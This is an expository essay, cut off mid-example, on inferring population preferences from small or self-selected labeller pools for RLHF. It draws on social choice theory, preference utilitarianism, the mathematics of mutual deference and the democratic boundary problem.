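# Learning aggregate human preferences from small or unrepresentative labeller pools

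## Labeller pools, populations and rules for combining preferences

Many AI systems learn how to behave from human preferences. Developers show people samples of a system's output, ask which they prefer, and train the system to produce more of what people chose. Only a small share of the people whom the system will affect answer these questions, so developers use their answers to infer what the whole group prefers. Learning aggregate human preferences from a small or unrepresentative group of labellers is the problem of when that inference holds and how it fails. The problem is partly statistical, but it also belongs to moral philosophy and social choice theory (the study of procedures that turn many votes or preferences into one decision), because someone has to decide whose preferences matter and how to weigh them against each other.

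### Who counts and who answers

The *population* is everyone whose preferences should count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use the term "stakeholder population" for the people whom an AI system will affect, and whose preferences its developers would therefore ideally consider. Developers can rarely question all of them, so they collect and learn from the judgments of a smaller group, the *labeller pool*. A pool is *self-selected* when its members decided for themselves to take part, as when users volunteer ratings of a chatbot's replies.

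A person has *standing* if she is entitled to have her preferences counted. Most people with standing never enter the pool, and some people in the pool may lack it, such as a hired labeller who judges replies for a product that neither she nor anyone she knows will use. Some of those with standing could not answer if asked, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and non-human animals might need dedicated representatives.

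An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, choice or score. The formal part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* opens with the simplest case, in which each person casts +1 for one option or −1 for the other, and the rule is a function from the full list of votes to a decision. Majority rule adds the votes and decides by the sign of the total. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by a number attached to the voter, and a dictatorship ignores every vote except one. The definition takes the set of voters as given, so majority rule among two people is a different function from majority rule among three, and someone must decide who belongs in the set before a rule can be applied. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from work by Seth Baum, that social choice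 procedures seem unable to settle the deeper questions of standing, measurement and aggregation.

### Preference utilitarianism

One aggregation rule has a long philosophical defence behind it. According to *preference utilitarianism*, the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, summed over everyone and weighted by strength. Write $u_i(x)$ for the strength with which person $i$ favours outcome $x$, with negative numbers for opposition. For a population of $n$ people, the rule picks the outcome with the largest total:

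$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)$$

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, describes a teacher with two students waiting at his office. He wants to cycle there because the weather is beautiful, and this preference has strength 4. The students want him to arrive quickly by car, and their preferences against the bicycle have strengths 3 and 2. The total for cycling is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive. A majority vote would give the same result. If his own preference had strength 6, the total would be 1, so he ought to cycle, but a majority vote would still choose the car.

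The economist John Harsanyi reached utilitarianism by imagining a rational chooser with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. That chooser maximises expected utility, which is the average over everyone. With a fixed number of people, the average ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), argued from the nature of moral judgment that if I say I ought to do something to you, I am committed to the same treatment if I were in your place with your desires. If I fully grasp what that would be like, Hare thought, I acquire a preference about that imagined case as strong as yours, and I then balance all these preferences as I would balance conflicting wishes of my own. Rabinowicz examines a gap in this argument. The acquired preferences are about different imagined situations, so it is unclear whether they conflict and need balancing.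 Peter Singer brought the view to a wide readership in *Practical Ethics* (1979) and applied it to animals as well as people.

Whatever its foundation, the rule requires preference strengths that are comparable between people. Suppose the students' scale gives the same strength a number twice as large as the teacher's scale does. On his scale, their 3 and 2 become 1.5 and 1, so the total turns positive and he may cycle, even though nobody's ranking of bicycle and car has changed. Rankings alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, don't show how strongly anyone prefers anything or how one person's preference compares with another's. The utilitarian sum requires what social choice theorists call unit comparability. You can add a different constant to each person's numbers, since that changes every outcome's total by the same amount, but any multiplication must use the same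 factor for everyone.

One proposal for such a common unit sets the top of each person's scale at their most preferred alternative and the bottom at their least preferred. This gives the comparison a definite meaning, but arguably an unfair one, because it treats a person content with cheap food as no better off than a person who has expensive tastes and gets caviar. Rabinowicz calls the assumption of a common scale "highly contentious" but grants it for the sake of argument, since Hare took it more or less for granted. A developer who wanted to build a preference-utilitarian system would have to pick a scale, and that choice would determine the outcome in some cases.

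### How a system learns from comparisons

The standard method for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between the model's replies and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores any reply by how much people would prefer it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score well.

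In an example comparison from Lambert, a user writes that he has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply tells him that he will be fine and should practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick practice run followed by rest. A labeller picks one, and the developers store the user's message with the chosen reply and the rejected one.

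To get from thousands of such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of replies A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The more A's score exceeds B's, the more likely a person is to choose A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives the true worth of each option plus a random error, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

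In the last step, the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the scores as the language model drifts from its starting version, partly because the reward model is accurate only for text fairly close to what it learned from, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected replies, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts as a large gain in simplicity. It still learns from the same comparisons, usually through the same Bradley-Terry formula.

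RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes current practice as a mix of training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training mainly affects style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and people differ on these.

The usual mathematics makes little allowance for such differences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formal model, which has one human with one reward function. In practice many people label, and the developers fit one set of scores to all their answers together. This aggregates the labellers' preferences even if nobody chose a rule for doing so, and Conitzer and colleagues call such aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed". *Mapping Social Choice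 Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) proposes treating the reward model openly as a voting rule, though RLHF differs from a textbook election, in which a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate. In RLHF each labeller sees only a few pairs of the endless possible replies, nobody guarantees which labellers see which pairs, the labellers may not resemble the public, and the result has to cover replies that no labeller ever saw.

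The fitted scores are also not the utilities used in preference utilitarianism. When a pool splits over two replies, the gap between their scores grows with how lopsided the split is, not with how much either side cares. A pool in which everybody leans slightly and wavers can produce the same gap as a pool of two firm camps of unequal size. Some developers ask labellers how much better the chosen reply is, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. Even a developer who kept it could not know whether two labellers who both answer four on a five-point scale have equally strong preferences, because each labeller may use the scale differently.

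### Ten thousand people and one assistant

Take a population of 10,000 people who will all use the same AI assistant. Of these, 3,000 want a frank assistant, one that tells a user plainly that his business plan will fail. The other 7,000 want a cautious one, which would list the risks and suggest that he talk to an accountant. The developer can release only one version and learns what people want from a labeller pool. For now each preference is *first-order*: it concerns the assistant and makes no reference to what other people prefer. (People can also have *deferring* preferences, that others should get what they want, and these make trouble of their own.)

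Suppose the assistant turns out to be frank, although most of the population wanted the opposite. Something seems to have gone wrong, but the outcome alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The developer may have used a bad rule for combining answers. Even if all 10,000 people answered sincerely and after reflection, a rule that gave extra weight to the heaviest users could turn a minority of people into a majority of votes. More labellers therefore cannot fix a bad rule. Whether the frank result is a mistake depends on what the right rule is. It is a mistake under majority rule, but it might not be under preference utilitarianism if the 3,000 care a great deal and the 7,000 hardly mind. A headcount doesn't measure how much people care.

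The developer could make a different mistake by choosing the wrong people to count. Suppose she counts only paying customers, most of whom want frankness. She could question every one of them, combine their answers by an excellent rule, and still serve the wrong people. Or she might count only *endorsers*, the people who accept the aggregation rule itself. A statistician cannot detect this mistake by comparing the pool with the population, because the population itself is wrongly defined.

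Even if the 10,000 people are the right population, the pool can be a bad sample of them. A random pool of twenty might contain a majority for frankness by bad luck, and a larger random pool would make that less likely. A self-selected pool can be biased in a way that adding more people doesn't fix. If people who like frankness also like arguing with chatbots and volunteering their opinions, recruiting ten times as many volunteers will reproduce the same bias and make the result look more precise.

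Finally, labellers' answers may not express their preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of this problem, drawn from survey research and psychology. A labeller with no view may pick a reply because the task requires an answer. Another may form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the wording or order of the replies brought to mind, and choose differently next week. Labellers may also interpret the question differently. When asked which reply is more "helpful", one may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In the example, a man who wants a cautious assistant might mark the frank reply as more helpful only because it contains more information. His answer would be sincere and stable, but it would mislead the developer about the assistant he wants.

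Conitzer and colleagues ask four questions about RLHF that come close to this division: which humans judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how developers combine the judgments, and how the judgments relate to people's actual preferences. But "which humans" covers two of the faults above, and they need different remedies. Better recruitment can repair a bad sample but not a wrong decision on standing, which people have to argue about on moral or political grounds.

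Ghafouri and colleagues argue that whether labellers' answers are valid comes logically before how to combine them. They have some evidence that this matters in practice. Working with two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They concede that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, probably do record real preferences. They worry about contested value judgments, and the choice between a frank reply and a cautious one is such a judgment.

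The size of the change shows that the results depend heavily on which annotators are kept. It is weaker evidence that the removed annotators had no preferences, since a person can waver over a hard comparison and still care about the answer. An annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" would also pass a consistency check, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge of such cases. If people who prefer cautious answers find these comparisons harder and contradict themselves more often than people who prefer frank ones, the filter will remove more of them, leaving more consistent answers from a less representative sample.

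## What preference utilitarianism yields when only its supporters are counted

A developer who wants to combine preferences by the utilitarian sum might question only endorsers, the people who accept that rule, since none of them could object to how she adds up their answers. Whether people who reject the rule also have standing is a separate question. Endorsers are unusual labellers, because someone who accepts preference utilitarianism presumably wants other people to get what they want. If endorsers report that wish along with their other preferences, the developer will add it to the same calculation it came from. According to one argument against preference utilitarianism, the rule then undermines itself, because people who take it seriously keep giving up their own preferences until they have none left to combine.

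### Ben defers to Alice

Suppose there are two people, Alice and Ben, and two possible outcomes, A and B. Alice gives A a utility of 10 and B 5. Ben gives A 3 and B 6. Ben then becomes convinced of preference utilitarianism and decides that he should want whatever it recommends. He averages his utilities with Alice's and adopts the result, 6.5 for A and 5.5 for B. Alice has no interest in the theory and keeps her original utilities.

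Ben's new preferences change the inputs to the rule, so a conscientious utilitarian should apparently run the calculation again. The next round gives him 8.25 and 5.25, and the round after gives him 9.125 and 5.125. Each round halves the gap between his values and Alice's. After $k$ rounds he values A at $10 - 7/2^k$ and B at $5 + 1/2^k$, which approach her 10 and 5.

With these numbers the process does not harm the decision, because A leads by 13 to 11 from the start. It does harm when the utilitarian's side ought to win. In Rabinowicz's example, the teacher ought to cycle if his preference for it has strength 6, since his two students' preferences for the car have strengths of only 3 and 2. If he replaces his preference with the average of all three, as Ben did, it becomes +1/3. The students' preferences stay the same, so the new total is 1/3 − 3 − 2, or about −4.67, and he ought to drive.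 Adopting the rule as his own preference has reversed the rule's original result.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Let $m$ utilitarians average everyone's utilities while $h$ holdouts refuse to budge. After one round the utilitarians all have the same utility for a given outcome, since they averaged the same list. Call it $u$, and call the holdouts' total $H$. The next round gives

$$u' = \frac{mu + H}{m + h}$$

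which stops changing only when $u = H/h$, the holdouts' average. Ninety-nine utilitarians living with one Alice will therefore come round to Alice's view, though slowly, since each round closes 1% of the gap and they need 69 rounds to get halfway. With two holdouts they end up midway between the two. However many utilitarians there are, their original preferences drop out.

The argument has much less force against a pool that contains only endorsers. Suppose Alice converts as well. If she and Ben revise at the same time, both move to 6.5 for A and 5.5 for B in the first round and stay there, because their numbers now match. Their totals are 13 for A and 11 for B, the same as before anyone converted. But if they take turns, with Ben going first and each averaging their own numbers with the other's latest ones, they settle at about 7.67 and 5.33. This gives Alice's original preferences twice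 the weight of Ben's, because he deferred to her before she deferred to him.

### Deference by degrees

Oddly, Ben's procedure uses his original 3 and 6 only in the first round. A preference utilitarian would have no reason to care about those numbers if they stopped describing anybody's actual preferences once Ben revised his utilities. But people who convert to a moral theory don't usually lose their tastes. A utilitarian who gives a friend her concert ticket may still have wanted to hear the concert.

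A more realistic model keeps the first-order preferences as a permanent input. Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the utilities that Ben and Alice assign to an outcome when each ignores what the other wants. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for how far each defers, from 0 for someone who doesn't defer at all to 1 for someone who only defers. Their overall utilities are then

$$U_1 = (1-d_1)v_1 + d_1U_2, \qquad U_2 = (1-d_2)v_2 + d_2U_1$$

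Each utility depends on the other, so the equations have to be solved together. Putting the expression for $U_2$ into Ben's equation gives

$$U_1 = (1-d_1)v_1 + d_1(1-d_2)v_2 + d_1d_2U_1$$

Collecting the $U_1$ terms and dividing, which is possible unless both people have $d = 1$, gives

$$U_1 = \frac{(1-d_1)v_1 + d_1(1-d_2)v_2}{1-d_1d_2}$$

and Alice's utility has the same form with the subscripts swapped. Adding the two produces the quantity that a preference utilitarian would maximise:

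$$U_1 + U_2 = \frac{(1-d_1)(1+d_2)\,v_1 + (1-d_2)(1+d_1)\,v_2}{1-d_1d_2}$$

The two weights always add up to 2, so deference only moves influence from one person to the other. Each person's share is proportional to $(1-d)/(1+d)$.

| Ben's deference | Alice's deference | Weight on Ben's first-order preferences | Weight on Alice's first-order preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
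| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | undetermined | undetermined |

When both defer by half, the sum of their utilities is still $v_1 + v_2 = 13$. Ben's utility for A rises from 3 to about 5.33, while Alice's falls from 10 to about 7.67. Any other equal degree of deference below 1 gives the same total. If everyone in a larger group gives weight $d$ to the average utility of all the others, then $S = (1-d)V + dS$, where $V$ is the sum of first-order utilities and $S$ is the sum of overall utilities. So $S = V$ whenever $d$ is less than 1.

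If both have $d = 1$, the equations reduce to $U_1 = U_2$ and $U_2 = U_1$, which any shared number solves. The pair could both value A at 7 and B at 2, or the reverse, and nothing about either person favours one solution over the other. Each wants only what the other wants, so the rule has no independent preferences to aggregate. This is the only case in which the rule fails completely for a pool made up entirely of endorsers, and it requires people with no tastes of their own, whereas even devoted utilitarians have some, such as wanting food when they are hungry.

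Uneven deference is more common, and therefore more serious. With $d_1 = 0.8$ and $d_2 = 0.2$, the common denominator is $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$. Ben's weight is $0.2 \times 1.2 / 0.84$, about 0.29, and Alice's is $0.8 \times 1.8 / 0.84$, about 1.71. Her first-order preferences count six times as much as his, although the sum was supposed to treat them equally. A pool of endorsers will contain people who have internalized the theory and people who merely agree with it, so the sum will give the most weight to those who defer least.

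Economists have studied equations like these for decades, mostly to describe families. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, credit Paul Samuelson with separating a person's "first-level" utility, which depends only on her own consumption, from a "second-level" utility that also depends on how well other people are doing. They collect examples in which mutual concern leads to equations with no solution or more than one. If each person's utility equals one plus the other's, there is no solution, since each would have to exceed the other by one. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1, so a loving couple could be happy together or miserable together in the same circumstances.

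A third example has exactly one solution and is stranger. Each person's utility is her own enjoyment $x$ plus twice the other person's utility, which gives

$$u_1 = -\frac{x_1 + 2x_2}{3}$$

for one of them and the mirror image for the other. Two people who enjoy their own lives and love each other would both be worse off whenever either enjoyed life more. No process of adjustment would lead a real couple there. If one person's enjoyment fell by 1, the other's utility would fall by 2, which would take a further 4 from the first person's, and the decline would never stop.

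Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and its utilities don't run away like this. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when interdependent utilities determine a unique utility for each person over the ways of dividing goods. He showed that the well-behaved systems can be studied using dominant-diagonal matrices, in which, roughly, each person's own entry outweighs the entries for everyone else. His earlier paper *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) presents a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* (2005) credits him with discovering a transition point in altruistic utility functions and extends the finding to relationships that need not be altruistic. In linear systems like the last example, the signs flip once the product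 of the two people's weights on each other exceeds 1. Ben and Alice's equations never pass that point, because neither $d$ can exceed 1, and they reach it only when both people defer completely.

Coherence is therefore easy to get, but it doesn't make the sum fair. Ray and Vohra's main theorem concerns people who affect one another only through their utilities. Given coherence and some technical conditions, every equilibrium among them is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An outcome chosen with weights of 0.29 and 1.71 is also Pareto optimal, so a check for efficiency would not reveal that Ben's preferences had almost stopped counting.

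### Leaving some preferences out

The obvious fix is to count only first-order preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for something close to this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he separated personal preferences, about a person's own enjoyment of goods, from external preferences, about who else should have them. In his example, some people who never swim want the town to build a swimming pool because they admire athletes. If the town adds their votes to the swimmers' votes, Dworkin argued, it counts the swimmers' preferences twice. According to *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020), the decision analysts Bell and Keeney similarly recommended that a model of altruistic choice include only the value each person gets from her own outcome, to avoid double counting and an endless chain of comparisons.

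Simon and colleagues disagree with that advice. They argue that when two altruists go out to dinner, each may care about everything that makes the evening good for the other, including the other's altruism, so a model that records only enjoyment of the meal misdescribes them. They prove that in most cases one can untangle these mutual references and express each person's values in terms of both people's separate outcomes. This removes the endless chain but not the double counting in a social total. Ben and Alice's equations untangle at 0.8 and 0.2, and the sum is still lopsided. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they model individuals and do not try to find the best outcome for a group.

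Counting only first-order preferences has its own drawback, because it can select an outcome that nobody prefers overall. Suppose that, for the same pair, outcome A beats outcome B by 6 in Ben's first-order preferences and loses by 3 in Alice's. The first-order sum favours A by 3. But Ben defers by 0.8, and solving the equations shows that he prefers B overall by about 0.86, while Alice prefers it by about 2.57. A developer who counted only first-order preferences would still choose A.

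A related difficulty arises in theories of what makes a single life go well. If a good life is one in which a person gets what he most wants, then nobody can knowingly sacrifice himself, because whatever he chooses is by definition best for him. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011) discusses Mark Overvold's case of a father who most wants to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident so that his life insurance will pay the fees. Overvold proposed that, roughly speaking, only desires involving oneself should count towards one's welfare. Richard Brandt, who had defended the desire theory, conceded that a person must have some desires whose satisfaction does not add to his welfare.

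Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. It would ignore a parent's desire for his children's success, or a fan's desire that her team win tonight, though these may be what they care about most. He proposes instead to compare how well each possible life would satisfy the desires the person has while living it. A long and fairly contented life can contain more satisfied desires than one cut short, so the father did give something up. This answers the objection about sacrifice without excluding any desires. It helps less with adding up preferences across people, because the father's desire that his sons flourish is still counted alongside the sons' own desires.

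Harsanyi instead excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, on the ground that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people and can't oblige anyone to assist ill will. Hare's argument needs a similar exception, because I don't acquire every preference that I imagine having. As Rabinowicz objects, knowing that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist doesn't make me want to cause it. But excluding malice requires someone to decide which preferences are corrupt, using values that the people excluded may not share. It also doesn't exclude endorsers' deferring preferences, because these are benevolent.

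Whether Ben's deference should count depends on its source. If he defers because he is fond of Alice, a weight of 0.29 may be what he wants, and a developer who restored him to equal weight would be overriding his choice to favour her. If he defers only because he accepts preference utilitarianism, treating that acceptance as one more preference leaves him with less weight than the theory gives him, since it weights his first-order preferences equally with Alice's. He could then object to the result on utilitarian grounds. For people who endorse the theory, counting first-order preferences is therefore the better fix, at least where their deference has no other source.

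Carrying it out is harder. A labeller's choices reflect her overall utility, in which her own tastes and her concern for others are already mixed. A developer who somehow knew both people's overall utilities and degrees of deference could recover Ben's first-order utility from

$$v_1 = \frac{U_1 - d_1U_2}{1-d_1}$$

but the division magnifies errors. If Ben defers by half, a mistake of 0.1 in measuring $U_1$ becomes a mistake of 0.2 in $v_1$. If he defers by 0.99, it becomes a mistake of 10, as large as any utility in the original example. It is more practical to ask him what he wants for his own use, though he may find the question hard to answer if he has spent years learning not to think that way.

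### What the rule is for

Ben's trouble began when he took preference utilitarianism as an account of what to want, and it isn't obvious that he should have. Someone deciding how to act has to settle both what she values and how best to get it, and preference utilitarianism could answer either question. If it answers the first, everyone should want everyone else's wants satisfied, and if everyone complied fully, nobody would want anything in particular.

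If preference utilitarianism is about how to get what one already values, it becomes advice to cooperate, because people are more inclined to help those who help them. Everyone keeps their own preferences, so the regress never starts, and even a thorough egoist could follow the advice. But the reason to help someone is then weaker when she can do little in return, which would leave out many of those whom preference utilitarians most wanted to include, such as the animals Singer defended. A person who held the rule as both a value and a strategy would also count her neighbours twice.

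One can also read preference utilitarianism as a rule for whoever decides on behalf of a group, and this reading best fits the developer's situation. A citizen who believes in majority rule votes for the candidate she prefers, not the one she expects to win, and accepts the result. Similarly, an endorser could tell the developer which assistant she would like to use and leave the developer to take other people's preferences into account. Accepting the rule doesn't require her to apply it to her own answer first.

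A follower of Hare can't adopt this reading so easily, because Hare derived the rule from a single person's moral thinking. Rabinowicz examines two ways of completing that derivation, which differ on whether the person's original preferences survive, the problem in Ben's case. In the version Rabinowicz worked out with Bertil Strömberg, the teacher starts with three preferences about cycling, his own +4 and the students' −3 and −2, which he has made his own. He must replace them with one uniform preference, as close as possible to the originals. With ordinary geometric distance, the closest is the average, −1/3. He no longer has his original +4, just as Ben no longer had his 3 and 6 after the first round.

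That averaging step also depends on how one measures distance. If one simply adds up the changes, the uniform preference closest to +6, 0 and −3 is 0, whereas the geometric measure gives the average, +1. Rabinowicz points out that the geometric measure gives extra weight to large departures from any one person's preference, which resembles a concern for fairness. Utilitarians officially have no such concern, and he admits that he doesn't know why this measure should yield their answer.

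In the other version, which Daniel Elstein suggested to Rabinowicz, the teacher keeps all three preferences. He treats each as a partial reason that applies in every position, whether he is himself or one of the students, and then balances them, so that +4 − 3 − 2 gives −1 and he drives. The +4 preference remains, though it is outweighed. Rabinowicz discusses this proposal as a way of closing the gap in Hare's argument, but it is also useful for pools of endorsers, because someone who reasons this way still has a first-order preference to report when a developer asks for one.

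Preference utilitarianism might settle conflicts between people's moral views as well as between their tastes. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe without life, in which nothing matters. He then adds Chris, whose only ethical belief is that he must build domino towers, and Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent them. If Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, he argues, it deserves twice the consideration, and there should be no towers. Extending this to any finite number of beings gives preference utilitarianism.

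Tomasik's approach gives the rule something definite to do, but it counts ethical beliefs among the inputs, and an endorser's ethical belief is the rule itself. Suppose this universe also contains Eve, who believes, with strength 3, in doing whatever the total favours. Chris contributes +1 and Dorothy −2, so the total is −4 if Eve opposes the towers and +2 if she supports them. Either position is consistent with her belief, as in the case of the couple who could be happy or miserable together. Telling Eve to leave her own belief out of the total solves the problem, since the other two sum to −1. This does not help if the universe contains only several Eves, because each Eve's position still depends on the others'. The rule then has no more to work on than in Tomasik's lifeless universe, even though everyone has a strong moral conviction.

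### What endorsers believe about everyone else

Unlike the closed worlds of Ben, Alice and Eve, a real pool of endorsers leaves most people out. A preference utilitarian in the pool wants everyone's preferences satisfied, including those of the people outside it, who mostly have ordinary likes and dislikes and have never heard of the rule. Her preferences therefore have some content even if she defers to others completely.

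In the earlier example, 3,000 of the AI assistant's 10,000 users want it frank and 7,000 want it cautious. If a preference for frankness counts as +1, a preference for caution counts as −1, and everyone cares equally, the population's average is −0.4, so the rule favours caution. The developer questions twenty endorsers, fifteen of whom prefer frankness, so their first-order average is +0.5. If they report only their own tastes, she wrongly builds the frank assistant. If they know what the other users want and defer completely, each reports −0.4 and she builds the cautious one. The same deference made the rule collapse in a closed pool, but here it would correct a badly skewed sample. Halfway deference would not be enough, because the pool's average would be half of 0.5 plus half of −0.4, or +0.05, which narrowly favours frankness.

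The correction works only if the endorsers know what people outside the pool want. Hare assumes that his moral thinker knows this, but no labeller knows what thousands of strangers want. Suppose the twenty judge by their friends and believe that 60% of users want frankness. They then estimate the average at +0.2. If they defer completely, each of them reports +0.2, and the frank assistant wins by a clear margin.

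Simon and colleagues find the same problem with only two people. They note that one person's estimate of how much the other values various outcomes may not resemble the other's own valuation. To build a model in which the two match, they have to require that if one person thinks going from a small gift to a medium one pleases the recipient as much as going from medium to large, the recipient agrees. Couples and close friends may nearly meet this condition. An endorser thinking about thousands of users would need to be right about how strongly those users feel as well as which assistant they prefer.

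The developer can't tell which answers reflect an endorser's own taste and which reflect her beliefs about what other people want. Suppose an endorser who defers by half reports that she is indifferent between the two assistants. She may have no preference and think the public is evenly divided, or she may love frankness but believe that everyone else wants caution, so that her taste and her belief cancel out. The developer could ask her separately what she wants and what she thinks other people want, but her second answer would still be a guess that only data from those people could correct.

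## Whether a pool can settle who should be counted

If a developer recruits only people who accept her rule for combining preferences, their agreement is no evidence for the rule. They may also agree to ignore anyone who rejects it, but that doesn't show that she can disregard what outsiders want. Suppose 300 of the assistant's 10,000 users are preference utilitarians and she invites only those 300. She will find 100% support for preference utilitarianism, just as she would have found 100% support for majority rule if she had invited only people who believe in it.

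If the 300 were building an assistant only for their own use, it would be enough that they all accept the rule. But if the developer gives the same assistant to the other 9,700 users, those users can object that they never agreed to let the 300 decide for them. Another vote among the 300 would not answer this objection, however large the majority.

### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this difficulty the boundary problem, which Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, describes as the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision. A group cannot settle it from scratch by voting, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters. An earlier vote could choose them, but that vote would need voters too, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory has no principled way out. He wrote that a community's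 decisions, however fair its procedures, depend on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to it. Robert Goodin, who quotes Whelan in Bowman's collection, finds this answer unsatisfactory because it would undermine the legitimacy of every democratic law.

Existing voters also have a reason to keep others out, since each new voter dilutes their power. Goodin recalls that before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* hoped that middle-class men who won the vote would help workers win it too, but once they had it, they were slow to extend it. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against giving women the vote in federal elections, and they accepted the change only in 1971. The large majority among men in 1959 could hardly show that only men should vote.

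The most common solution is to decide who counts by a principle rather than by the group's own votes. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion", but he also worried that it had opened Pandora's box. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much. The principle is just as hard to limit for an AI assistant. If a frank answer persuades a user to close his business, it affects his employees, who may never have used the assistant.

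Goodin found a deeper difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. A frank assistant and a cautious one would help and harm different people, so the developer can't list everyone affected until she knows which one she will build. Goodin avoids the circle by including everyone any possible decision might affect, but this comes close to giving everybody on earth a vote on everything. The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone a law binds, and Goodin argues that it too would extend the vote far beyond present electorates.

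Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. On this view, it might be fair to give the assistant's heaviest users extra votes if the choice affects them more. If we use strength of preference to measure how much a choice affects each person, a weighted vote between two options gives the same result as the preference-utilitarian sum.

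This version still requires the developer to decide what counts as a stake, although it seems to need no boundary because she can include everyone and give no weight to people with nothing at stake. A man who never uses the assistant may hate the idea of strangers getting frank advice, and his preference has some strength even though the advice never reaches him. She must also decide about beings who can't vote. Gustaf Arrhenius, also in Bowman's collection, proposes that "guardian angels" vote on behalf of future people. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, so a principle about who gets a vote can also determine what the voters should choose.

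*Defining the demos* (2012) rejects the all-affected principle because democracy is about people's agency. Only agents can have a vote, and some beings with interests, such as very young children, are not agents. On this view, theorists should ask what anyone may decide for others before asking who should decide. For example, if the developer could let each user choose frank or cautious answers, she might have no good reason to make users who prefer one accept the other. A vote matters more for things she can't vary for each user, such as what the assistant will refuse to do for anybody.

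### Rules that pass their own test

A group might try to justify its rule, though not its membership, by checking that the rule would choose itself in a vote. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) makes this idea precise. People rank the available rules by the outcomes each would produce, then apply their current rule to those rankings. If the rule selects itself, it is *self-selective* in that case.

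*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) illustrates the test with five voters and four options, which could be four versions of an assistant. The table gives the voters' rankings and those of two newcomers who join later.

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Three of the original five | Frank, balanced, cautious, formal |
| The other two | Balanced, cautious, formal, frank |
| First newcomer | Cautious, balanced, formal, frank |
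| Second newcomer | Formal, balanced, cautious, frank |

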